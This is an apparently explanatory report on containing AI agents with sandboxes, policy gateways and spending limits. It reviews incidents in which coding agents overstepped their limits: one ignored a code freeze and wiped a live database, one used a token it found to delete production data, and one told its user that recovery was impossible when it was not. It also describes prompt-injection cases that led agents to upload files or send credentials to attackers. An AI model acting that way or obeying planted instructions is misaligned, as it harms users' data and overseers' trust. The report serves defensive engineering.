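| Separate infrastructure | The payment service refuses larger refunds | The agent has another way to pay, or the service has the wrong settings |

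In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, argues that a system prompt can describe a boundary but can't enforce it. Training makes models harder to mislead, but an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A rule that compares a refund with $200 gives the same answer however many times an attacker tries.

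A check in the harness is also ordinary code, so no argument will change its result. But if the model's shell commands run on the same machine as the harness, they may be able to edit the harness's settings or read the payment key. Attackers can also reach the settings directly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a hook that an attacker had put in them would run as soon as a developer opened the downloaded project. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user agrees.

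*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents that operate a user's computer are insecure because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in one loop. Putting the whole agent in a virtual machine doesn't separate these three. The OpenClaw project, which develops one such agent, notes in its documentation that the loop, the credentials and the shell all remain inside the same boundary.

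### Sandboxes in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The sandbox support that OpenAI added on 15 April 2026 divides an agent into a harness and a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the harness handles the agent loop, model calls, approvals, traces and saved run state. The sandbox runs commands, installs software and edits files.

Suppose the shop has an agent that writes Python code to analyse last month's refunds. The code runs in the sandbox with a copy of the refund data, while the harness holds the payment key on another machine. If a customer's comment in the data contains instructions to steal the key, the code won't find it in the sandbox.

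The developer still has to set up this separation. The harness can also run inside the sandbox, which OpenAI calls convenient for prototypes, but this removes the boundary between them. The sample code in the April announcement uses a "Unix-local" sandbox, which creates a temporary workspace on the developer's computer. OpenAI's guide recommends this option for local development and offers Docker for container isolation. A developer who copies the sample into production may therefore get less isolation than the word "sandbox" suggests.

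A `Manifest` declares what a new sandbox contains, such as files, code repositories, external storage, environment variables and user accounts. File paths must stay inside the workspace, so an entry can't use `..` to reach a folder above it. For the refund analysis, the manifest could list one month's data and an output folder but leave out the rest of the customer database.

The manifest applies only to a fresh sandbox. If a run reuses an existing sandbox or starts from a snapshot, it gets the files left by earlier work. Deleting a file from the manifest therefore doesn't delete it from a resumed sandbox. Planted instructions can persist in the same way, and Anthropic warns that an agent may reload them every time it starts.

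Keeping the harness outside also makes long runs more reliable. If a container fails, the SDK can restore the saved files in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. Anthropic changed Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, for a similar reason. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security.

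Some work in the sandbox needs credentials, for example to download data. The manifest can supply them as environment variables, but code the model writes may be able to read those. OpenAI recommends giving the sandbox only narrow credentials and reviewing its files before moving them elsewhere. The payment key shouldn't be in the manifest.

### What the Agents API takes over

OpenAI runs the harness in the Agents API, and OpenAI's *Architecture* divides the work as follows:

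| Part of the system | OpenAI's job | The shop's job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and session | Run the loop, store the session, shorten old context and recover from failures | Send tasks and receive results |
| Function tools | Send each call to the shop and wait | Run the function and return its result |
| Remote MCP tools | Call the server directly | Choose the server and the permitted tools |
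| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Create and manage it | Choose its files, software and network access |
| Self-hosted sandbox | Send it commands | Start it, reconnect it, shut it down and save its files |

Calls to a function tool pass through the shop's code, which can check them. Calls to a remote MCP server bypass that code, as they do with hosted MCP connections in the Agents SDK, so the server or a gateway in front of it has to check them. OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes an `allowed_tools` setting that limits which tools the agent can find and call, but the setting doesn't limit the size of a refund.

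OpenAI-hosted sandboxes can connect to any outside host by default. A company can block all outbound connections or, according to OpenAI, limit them to up to 100 exact host names. But it currently can't do either if it runs an MCP server as a process inside the sandbox, because those servers require open network access.

The API has a vault for secrets. The sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the real key, so printing the variable that holds it shows only the placeholder. When code in the sandbox sends a request to an approved host, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. The vault works only in OpenAI-hosted sandboxes, so a company that runs its own has to provide similar protection itself.

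The placeholder prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If the payment company's host is on the approved list, code in the sandbox can use the key to request a refund, even though it can't read the key. Keeping the payment key in the shop's application and offering refunds through a function tool that checks them first seems safer. Deleting the key from the vault isn't enough if the shop needs to stop an agent quickly. According to OpenAI, deletion neither revokes the key with its provider nor stops a running session.

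The hosted service may also be unsuitable for some companies' data. OpenAI's *Agents API* states that the service stores data only in the United States and doesn't support zero data retention, even when the customer supplies the sandbox.

### A $200 refund rule in Amazon's policy gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes a gateway that offers a company's tools to agents as an MCP server. Its policy feature allows or denies each call that reaches the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that this check happens outside the agent's code, so the same rules can cover agents built by different teams.

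Suppose Anna signs in as customer C-1001 and asks for $80 back on order 4417. The gateway handles the agent's call like this:

| Element | Anna's refund |
|---|---|
| Identity | C-1001, from her login token |
| Requested action | `refund_order` |
| Arguments | Customer C-1001, order 4417, $80 |
| Rule | Allow refunds of up to $200 to the signed-in customer |
| Decision | Allow |
| Log | A record in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service |

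The shop writes the rule in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopRefunds___refund_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  principal.id == context.input.customer_id &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The first three conditions limit the rule to signed-in users, the refund tool and the shop's gateway. The rest compare the customer number in the login token with the one in the call, and check the amount in whole dollars. The rule assumes that the shop's login system puts the customer number in the token's subject field and that the tool requires both a customer number and an amount.

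With this as the only rule, the gateway would decide Anna's calls as follows:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refund $200 to C-1001 | Allow |
| Refund $201 to C-1001 | Deny |
| Refund $80 to C-2002 | Deny |
| Change a delivery address | Deny, because no rule permits it |

According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies everything that no `permit` rule covers, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any permission. If the shop finds a problem with refunds, it can block them all by adding one `forbid` rule, without changing the agent.

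The login token comes from the shop's login system, but the model fills in the arguments. The model could therefore request a refund for C-1001 on order 4471, which belongs to M. Weber. The rule has no access to the order database, so it would allow the call. The refund function has to look up the order, confirm that Anna owns it and send the money only to her original payment method.

The rule also needs a separate token for each customer. One of AWS's examples gives permission to a user named "refund-agent". If every customer's refund reaches the gateway under that one identity, the rule can't distinguish Anna from M. Weber. A shop that uses OpenAI's Agents API can supply an authorization header for a single session, so it should be able to pass Anna's own token to the gateway.

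### Why a daily total is also necessary

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If the gateway denies a $900 refund, the agent can request four refunds of $200 and one of $100, and the rule will allow all five.

The gateway can't add up amounts from separate calls. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use the caller's identity and the current call's arguments, but it has no field for earlier calls. A developer could add the day's total as another argument, but then the model would supply the total and could get it wrong.

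The shop therefore has to keep the total in the refund function behind the gateway or in the payment system. If *R* is the amount that Anna has already received in the past 24 hours, including refunds still in progress, and *D* is her daily limit, a new refund of *a* can go ahead only if

$$R + a \le D.$$

With a limit of $400, two of the agent's $200 refunds go through and the third fails. The function has to check the total and reserve the new amount in one operation. Otherwise, if Anna has received $250 and two $150 refund requests arrive together, each check may compute a total of exactly $400, and both refunds would go through, bringing her total to $550.

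A separate limit on the agent's total refunds reduces losses from faults that affect many customers. If a fault sends $200 to each of 1,000 customers, every refund passes the individual limits, and the shop loses $200,000. A total limit of $5,000 in 24 hours would cap the loss for that period. On a busy day, it would also hold up legitimate refunds, which the shop could send to staff for approval.

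### Release status and other vendors

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the feature's general release to 3 March 2026. OpenAI's April announcement called its sandbox support generally available, but in June the SDK guide still labelled sandbox agents a beta and warned that their defaults could change. The Agents API was also still in beta in late October.

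Google's callbacks, plugins and experimental tool confirmation, and Microsoft's function approvals, all run inside the application's harness, so they don't replace limits enforced outside the agent.

### Harm that these limits allow

The refund rule checks only the recipient and the amount, so it will allow an $80 refund whether the claim is true or false.

Network limits have a similar weakness. Claude Cowork's sandbox permitted connections to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. Outside researchers reported a case to Anthropic in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox, working as designed, allowed the upload because the files went to an approved address. Anthropic now blocks requests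 to its servers that don't carry the session's token.

The shop would have the same problem if it approved the payment company's address for looking up transactions and that address also accepted refund requests. The agent's key should permit only look-ups.

A gateway will also enforce a badly written rule exactly as written. In one example from AWS, the stated policy permits refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires the amount to be less than 500, so the gateway would deny a refund of exactly $500. Mistakes over units could cost far more. Copying a limit of 20,000 from a tool that counts in cents to one that counts in dollars would raise the limit from $200 to $20,000.

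AWS can generate Cedar rules from plain English and check them for some faults, including conditions that no call could meet and rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. These checks can't show whether the description matches what the shop intended. Testing calls just below, at and above the limit would expose both of the earlier errors.

Gateway policies can also include less predictable checks. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a rule that compares a guardrail's score, between 0 and 1, with a threshold. The gateway applies the threshold consistently, but the score can still be wrong.

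A configuration error can remove the protection. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* attaches the rules to the gateway in `ENFORCE` mode and lists using a different mode as one reason a policy might have no effect. To keep the tutorial simple, the gateway also accepts calls without a login, so anyone with its address could request refunds of less than $1,000. AWS tells developers to require authentication in production. Even with the right settings, the rules cover only calls that go through the gateway, so an agent that also has the payment company's key and an open network connection can bypass them and pay refunds directly.

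Assaraf gives an example of such an error from a cybersecurity test of Google's Gemini. By his account, a configuration mistake gave the agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognized the problem and stopped. He argues for independent limits, including network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and a separate authorization check.

Strong isolation can also make an agent harder to supervise. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork prevents a company's security software from inspecting the agent's activity. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

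### OpenAI's approach after July 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and tightened other safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards that reinforce one another: security measures that limit what a model can reach, monitoring that detects worrying behaviour, and alignment training that makes such behaviour less likely. OpenAI evidently no longer considers a sandbox enough by itself for its most capable models.

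The company also redesigned its network controls so that a single compromised program or service would not be enough to give a model unauthorized internet access. The additional monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment of the model's intent from the start of the test. In an interview for *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), he said that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, and that each change should lead to a new decision about its tools and whether it should continue. A gateway checks every call, but a rule based only on the current call would not detect that the agent had gradually gained access to more systems.

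These lessons come from research on unusually capable models with few restrictions. A shop's refund agent doesn't need 20% extra computing power for monitoring, but the shop can apply the same principle at low cost by giving the agent a payment key with limited permissions, checking each refund at the gateway and enforcing a daily refund limit in the payment system. A mistake in the gateway's settings would then be less likely to cause a large loss.

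### Measured results

The case for these controls rests mostly on how they work, because published measurements seldom show how much harm they prevent. For example, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt. Because the request came from the user, there was little to trigger the model's defences.

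Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outside address and keeping the credentials file out of reach. That is very plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report repeating the attack with those limits in place. All 25 attempts also used the same prompt, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

In the read-only test by Sankar and colleagues, fixed rules on tool calls stopped most attacks but also most legitimate work. This is the closest controlled comparison, although it did not test a commercial gateway.

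AWS's tutorial tests its rule with two calls: a $500 refund, which the gateway should allow, and a $2,000 refund, which it should deny. A few such tests are enough to show that a fixed rule works at those amounts, but the shop still needs to measure how many of its real errors the rule would catch.

It could start by applying the rule to past refunds. If 20 of 10,000 refunds were wrong, and five of those 20 exceeded $200 or went to someone other than the signed-in customer, the rule would have caught a quarter of the errors. This would also show how many correct refunds the rule would have blocked, but only a live comparison would show whether customers receive fewer wrong refunds.

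## Agents that damaged production systems

Two agents deleted live business databases, one at the software-business community SaaStr in July 2025 and the other at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. A third agent reportedly caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The evidence for that case is weaker because Amazon confirms the interruption but disputes the main account of it, which comes from unnamed employees. All three agents were coding products rather than agents a company had built with an SDK, but they depend on the same kinds of safeguards.

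### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

Replit sells a platform on which people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had spent nine days building an app for its community this way. According to SaaStr, the agent could write directly to the live data because Replit then used one database for both development and the published app. Lemkin hadn't realized this.

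He had declared a freeze on changes. Analytics India Magazine reported that a directive file contained the rule "No more changes without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries and ran a command that wiped the live data. Tech Issues Today, a small news site, gives the command as `npm run db:push`, which typically changes a database's structure to match the code. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July.

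The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin asked about recovering them, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked and SaaStr recovered its data. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin called the agent's answer a lie, but SaaStr also writes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which is a simpler explanation.

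Replit and its customer SaaStr largely agreed about the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure "unacceptable", according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Within 72 hours he had announced separate development and production databases, a one-click restore, a planning-only mode for the agent, and agent access to the documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but objected that users still could not enforce a code freeze.

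According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read it through a read-only copy. Changes to the live database's structure take effect only when the user publishes the app and approves them, and the platform flags any that could remove data. Apps that users had copied from other apps could still share the original's database until Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026.

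This protection covers the production database that Replit manages. An app can also use an outside database through a connection stored in its settings, and the agent presumably keeps whatever rights that connection grants. Publishing also drops a column's data if the user renamed the column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked during approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding tool Cursor was working on a routine task for the company, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The work was in the staging environment, which is meant for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

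1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete request, which removed the production database.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. He had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage.

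The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and e-mails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

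Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Railway's reply came from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and differs from Crane's account on several points:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token has full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | They were in the deleted volume and went with it | Railway also keeps copies off site, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
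| Railway's MCP server for agents | It uses the same weak permissions | It uses short-lived credentials for projects the user selects |

Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. Those that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works (one workspace, project or environment), and he mentions none that permits only one kind of operation. If Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, even a token confined to production might have allowed the deletion.

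Both accounts of the backups could be right, since Railway had a recent backup but Crane had no access to one. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

Abdelwahab also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through the MCP server, because it offers only a fixed set of tools. But the agent at PocketOS instead sent an ordinary web request with a token from the disk, which it could have done even with the MCP server installed.

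Some critics argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The distinction makes little difference to security, because an agent can use any credential in a file it can read.

Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and delays the deletion of backups too. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so an undo option might have cut the outage from days to minutes. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery. Crane's post, written before the recovery, lists changes for vendors to make but none to how PocketOS handles tokens.

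### Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The accounts describe Kiro's task only as resolving an issue.

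Amazon attributes the event to "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted or how engineers restored the service.

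The two explanations are compatible, because an overly broad access role would explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, and the agent's choice would explain why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but whether a person would have done so depends on what the agent knew when it chose to delete it.

Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that in this case it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

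The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Without more detail from either side, it is hard to count the incident as a documented case.

### Four questions about each incident

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the limit an instruction or enforced? | Instruction | Instruction | Enforced through an access role, but the role was too broad |
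| Did an approval step cover the action? | No, the agent only had an instruction to ask | Railway's API had none, and Crane doesn't report whether Cursor asked | Two-person approval existed but reportedly didn't apply |
| Did logs allow the cause to be found? | The command is known, the reason isn't | The command and token are known, the reason isn't | Amazon wrote an internal report but didn't publish it |
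| What would probably have stopped it, and at what cost to ordinary work? | A separate production database, but the agent couldn't repair live data directly | A token without the power to delete storage, but PocketOS would have more tokens to create and manage | A role without the power to delete the environment, but some repairs would have to wait for someone with more access |

When a company turns its instructions into enforced rules, their wording still matters. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain why it had deleted the database, it quoted a rule against running destructive `git` commands unless the user requested them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, but the agent had used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, so a harness that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion. Crane writes that his project also had its own safety rules,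 but he doesn't quote them.

It is also unclear whether an approval step failed at PocketOS. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but Crane doesn't report whether they were switched on or whether Cursor had permission to run commands unprompted. If someone had reviewed the command, the word `volumeDelete` should have worried them, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't indicate that it held production data.

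In both database cases, the agent itself gave the explanation for its action. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such explanations in response to a question, with the outcome already in the conversation. They may be correct, but they aren't a record of what led to the action. Replit's agent had also given Lemkin a false answer about the rollback.

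A trace would be better evidence. At PocketOS, the developer could check whether any tool result had identified the volume as production before the agent sent the delete request. If one had, the agent disregarded it, and a better description of the volume probably wouldn't have helped. If none had, a look-up that returned the environment's name might have prevented the mistake. Crane's account doesn't include this information.

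The logs may well have been good enough for Amazon. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem, but according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never released it, so outsiders can't check whether it supports the newspaper's account or Amazon's.

### What the missing safeguards would have done

The record shows which safeguards were absent or didn't apply. The claim that they would have prevented the damage is an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

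The case for separating development from production is strongest for Replit. SaaStr concludes that separation would have prevented the loss of live data entirely. That seems right for this command, which would have destroyed only test data if it had run against a separate development database. But PocketOS already had separate environments, and its agent crossed from one to the other with a token it found. Separation therefore protects live data only if the agent can't get production credentials.

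Separation also slows down ordinary work. If a customer's record is wrong, Replit's agent can find the error in the read-only copy, but the user has to correct it by hand. Publishing a change to the database's structure requires an extra approval and may briefly take the app offline.

PocketOS had several possible safeguards:

| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Cost to ordinary work |
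|---|---|---|
| A sandbox without the token file | Yes, unless the agent found another credential | Someone has to choose which files each task needs |
| A network rule that blocks Railway's API | Yes | The agent can't deploy or inspect the service itself |
| A confirmation outside the agent's reach, such as a text message | Probably, if the person read it carefully | Scripts that delete test volumes would stop and wait |
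| A 48-hour delay before deletion | No, but Crane could have undone it | Unwanted data stays for two more days |

A policy gateway would have helped only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway. The delay is probably the most useful of these measures because it works regardless of who sends the request or why, although customers may lose service until someone notices. Railway's chief executive wrote after the deletion that it shouldn't be possible and that the company had "evals for this". Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but they presumably wouldn't cover another company's agent that holds a valid token.

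The inference about peer review is weakest for Kiro. A second engineer might have approved the deletion, especially if the agent had presented it as a routine rebuild. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands that were far more obviously dangerous. In addition, Amazon's new rule applies to production access, and if one review opens access for a whole session, it may not cover a deletion the agent proposes an hour later.

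Removing the role's permission to delete would have been more reliable, but rebuilding an environment is sometimes the correct repair. The engineer would then have to ask someone with more access, perhaps in the middle of the night. The time needed to review every production change is easier to predict. If a team makes 30 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, it spends five hours a day on reviews.

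### Why incidents can't give failure rates

The three cases became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on social media and Amazon's employees talked to a newspaper. A company whose agent deletes a database has little reason to tell anyone if it restores a backup before anyone notices. In a post on Replit's user forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes spending eight hours recovering a production database after the platform connected to a different one. Nobody appears to have verified this report, and there may be many more like it.

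Suppose agents attempt *A* destructive actions. Safeguards stop a share *b* of them, and the public learns of a share *r* of the rest. The number of public incidents is then

$$I = A\,(1-b)\,r.$$

Counting incidents gives only *I*. Ten known deletions in a million runs would mean 20 actual deletions if the public learns of half of all deletions, and 1,000 if it learns of one in a hundred. Neither figure includes the attempts that safeguards stopped. Companies rarely publish those, and when they do, as Anthropic did for its classifier, they choose which ones to describe.

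Incident reports also can't show how well a safeguard works, because they leave out the companies where nothing went wrong. Suppose 900 companies keep separate databases and 100 don't, and 1% of each group loses live data. The public would hear of up to nine losses in the first group and one in the second. Separation would look harmful even though it made no difference. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since a popular model can appear in more incidents even if it makes fewer mistakes per run.

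Early reports can also exaggerate the damage. Analytics India Magazine reported that Lemkin's data was beyond recovery, and Crane wrote that three months of bookings were gone, but both got their data back. Incident collections can preserve these early accounts. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss". But in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's Russian-language report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026).

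An incident can show that a particular sequence of actions is possible, and a company can test its own systems for the same sequence. To repeat the PocketOS case, a developer could build a disposable copy of the company's systems, leave a token in an unrelated file and give the agent a task that fails because of a wrong credential. The agent may happen to choose a harmless fix, so the developer should also send the delete request to the copy by hand to see whether anything blocks it.

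## How companies use these features and what they report

Surveys can include companies where nothing went wrong, which incident reports leave out. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot. Most of the researchers work at universities, and two work at IBM, which sells an agent platform.

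Every survey question was optional, so the headline percentages rest on far fewer than 86 answers:

| Headline result | Answers | 95% confidence interval | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 | 56–79% | Steps an agent can take "until user input is required" |
| 74% of teams depend mainly on human evaluation | 31 | 57–86% | Whether a team uses any human check, alone or with other methods |
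| 38% name reliability as the top challenge | 29 | 23–56% | A category that also includes scalability, speed and limited computing power |

The respondents came from industry events, an online course and professional networks. The intervals are calculated as if the sample were random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The first result covers more than approval steps, because a chat agent also needs user input each time it finishes a reply. In the refund run, the support agent makes three tool calls, answers the customer and waits for the next message. The agent would probably count among the 47% that take four steps or fewer, although nobody approved the refund. For about 8% of the deployed agents, the main "user" is another program.

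When the researchers included prototypes and research systems, more agents could run for tens of steps or without any limit. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately restrict agents in production, and their interviews support this. But the survey compares different systems, so it is also possible that agents designed for long runs reach production less often.

Respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and 74% use human checks, 52% use a model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Human checks are therefore common, but these figures don't show that teams depend on them more than on other methods. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which split requests between two versions of an agent. Some teams have a model score its confidence in each answer, then send the doubtful ones to an expert and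 check a random sample of the rest.

Eleven of the 29 people who ranked their challenges put technical performance first, while five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance. In the interviews, teams described tests that missed important cases, errors that grew as tasks became more complex, and trouble connecting agents to older systems.

Many of these teams limit what an agent can access. Six allow it only to read data, and three run it in a sandbox or a simulated environment. One puts its own restricted functions between the agent and the production tools. Another gives the agent the same permissions as its user, but reports that the agent can get around them when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. Pan and colleagues don't report failure rates with and without any of these limits.

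The interviews also provide little evidence about agent SDKs, because 17 of the 20 teams had built their agents without an outside framework. They wanted a closer fit with their own systems, found the basic loop easy to write, or worked under security policies that banned certain libraries. In the survey, by contrast, 61% of deployed agents used a framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph, but that figure is based on fewer than 30 answers.

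The study is also limited to agents that reached at least a pilot. If abandoned projects also kept their agents to ten steps, the limit wouldn't explain why the others succeeded.

### Surveys of tracing, evaluation and oversight

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has larger numbers. The company received 1,340 responses to a public survey between 18 November and 2 December 2025. About 63% came from the technology industry, and half from organizations with fewer than 100 people. LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for tracing and evaluating agents, and people who follow the company are probably more likely than others to use such tools.

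| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some way of observing the agent | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed traces of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluation of live runs | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

These figures imply that at least 17% of the organizations with agents in production observe them but don't evaluate them. So probably fewer than 94% use what they observe to prevent failures.

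LangChain also reports that 59.8% use human review, in which people grade an agent's work during evaluation. The figure doesn't measure how many companies require human approval before a tool call runs.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

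McKinsey asked whether companies had decided how and when a person must check a model's output, which is its closest question to approval steps. A group of 92 "high performers" reported this practice more often than the other 1,429 respondents. But McKinsey defined that group by the profit and value its members attributed to AI, not by how often their systems failed. A profitable company may have more money for both AI and oversight.

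An earlier McKinsey survey, *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), did ask about incidents. People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organizations responded in December 2025 and January 2026. About 8% reported an AI-related incident, the same share as the year before. The share might have stayed the same because better safeguards offset the growing use of AI, or because companies failed to notice many incidents. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so it isn't a failure rate for agents.

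Only about a third of those organizations reached level three on a four-level scale of maturity in governing agents. Deloitte, another consulting firm, found that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years but only 21% have a mature way to govern them. These gaps may well be real, but both firms sell advice to companies that have them.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses technical records from more than 1,000 customers, which avoids the problem of relying on people's answers. But Datadog sells monitoring software, so these records can't show how common monitoring is among companies in general.

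### What developers disclose about their agents

User surveys don't show what the makers of agents have tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles information from public documents about 30 widely used agents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. It leaves out development frameworks such as the OpenAI Agents SDK but includes Claude Code, Codex and several platforms on which businesses build agents.

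The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product. They found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries:

| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat and coding agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories. The developers of 25 products disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found documented outside testing for only three. Four products had a safety report on the agent itself, which matters because a test of the model alone doesn't cover the tools, permissions and approval steps around it.

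Developers published information about safeguards more often than test results, but it was still patchy. They documented a way to pause or stop the agent for 20 products, detailed traces for ten and a sandbox or similar isolation for nine. Staufer and colleagues found no guardrails in the documentation for nine products. Platforms for building agents usually offer customers guardrails as options.

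HubSpot's agent platform, Breeze, requires human approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested Breeze's security, but gives neither the method nor the results.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had published and did not test the agents, so a completed entry doesn't show that a safeguard works. A safeguard may also exist where an entry is missing, because a company may keep its tests private. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments.

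### Legal reasons to keep logs and allow oversight

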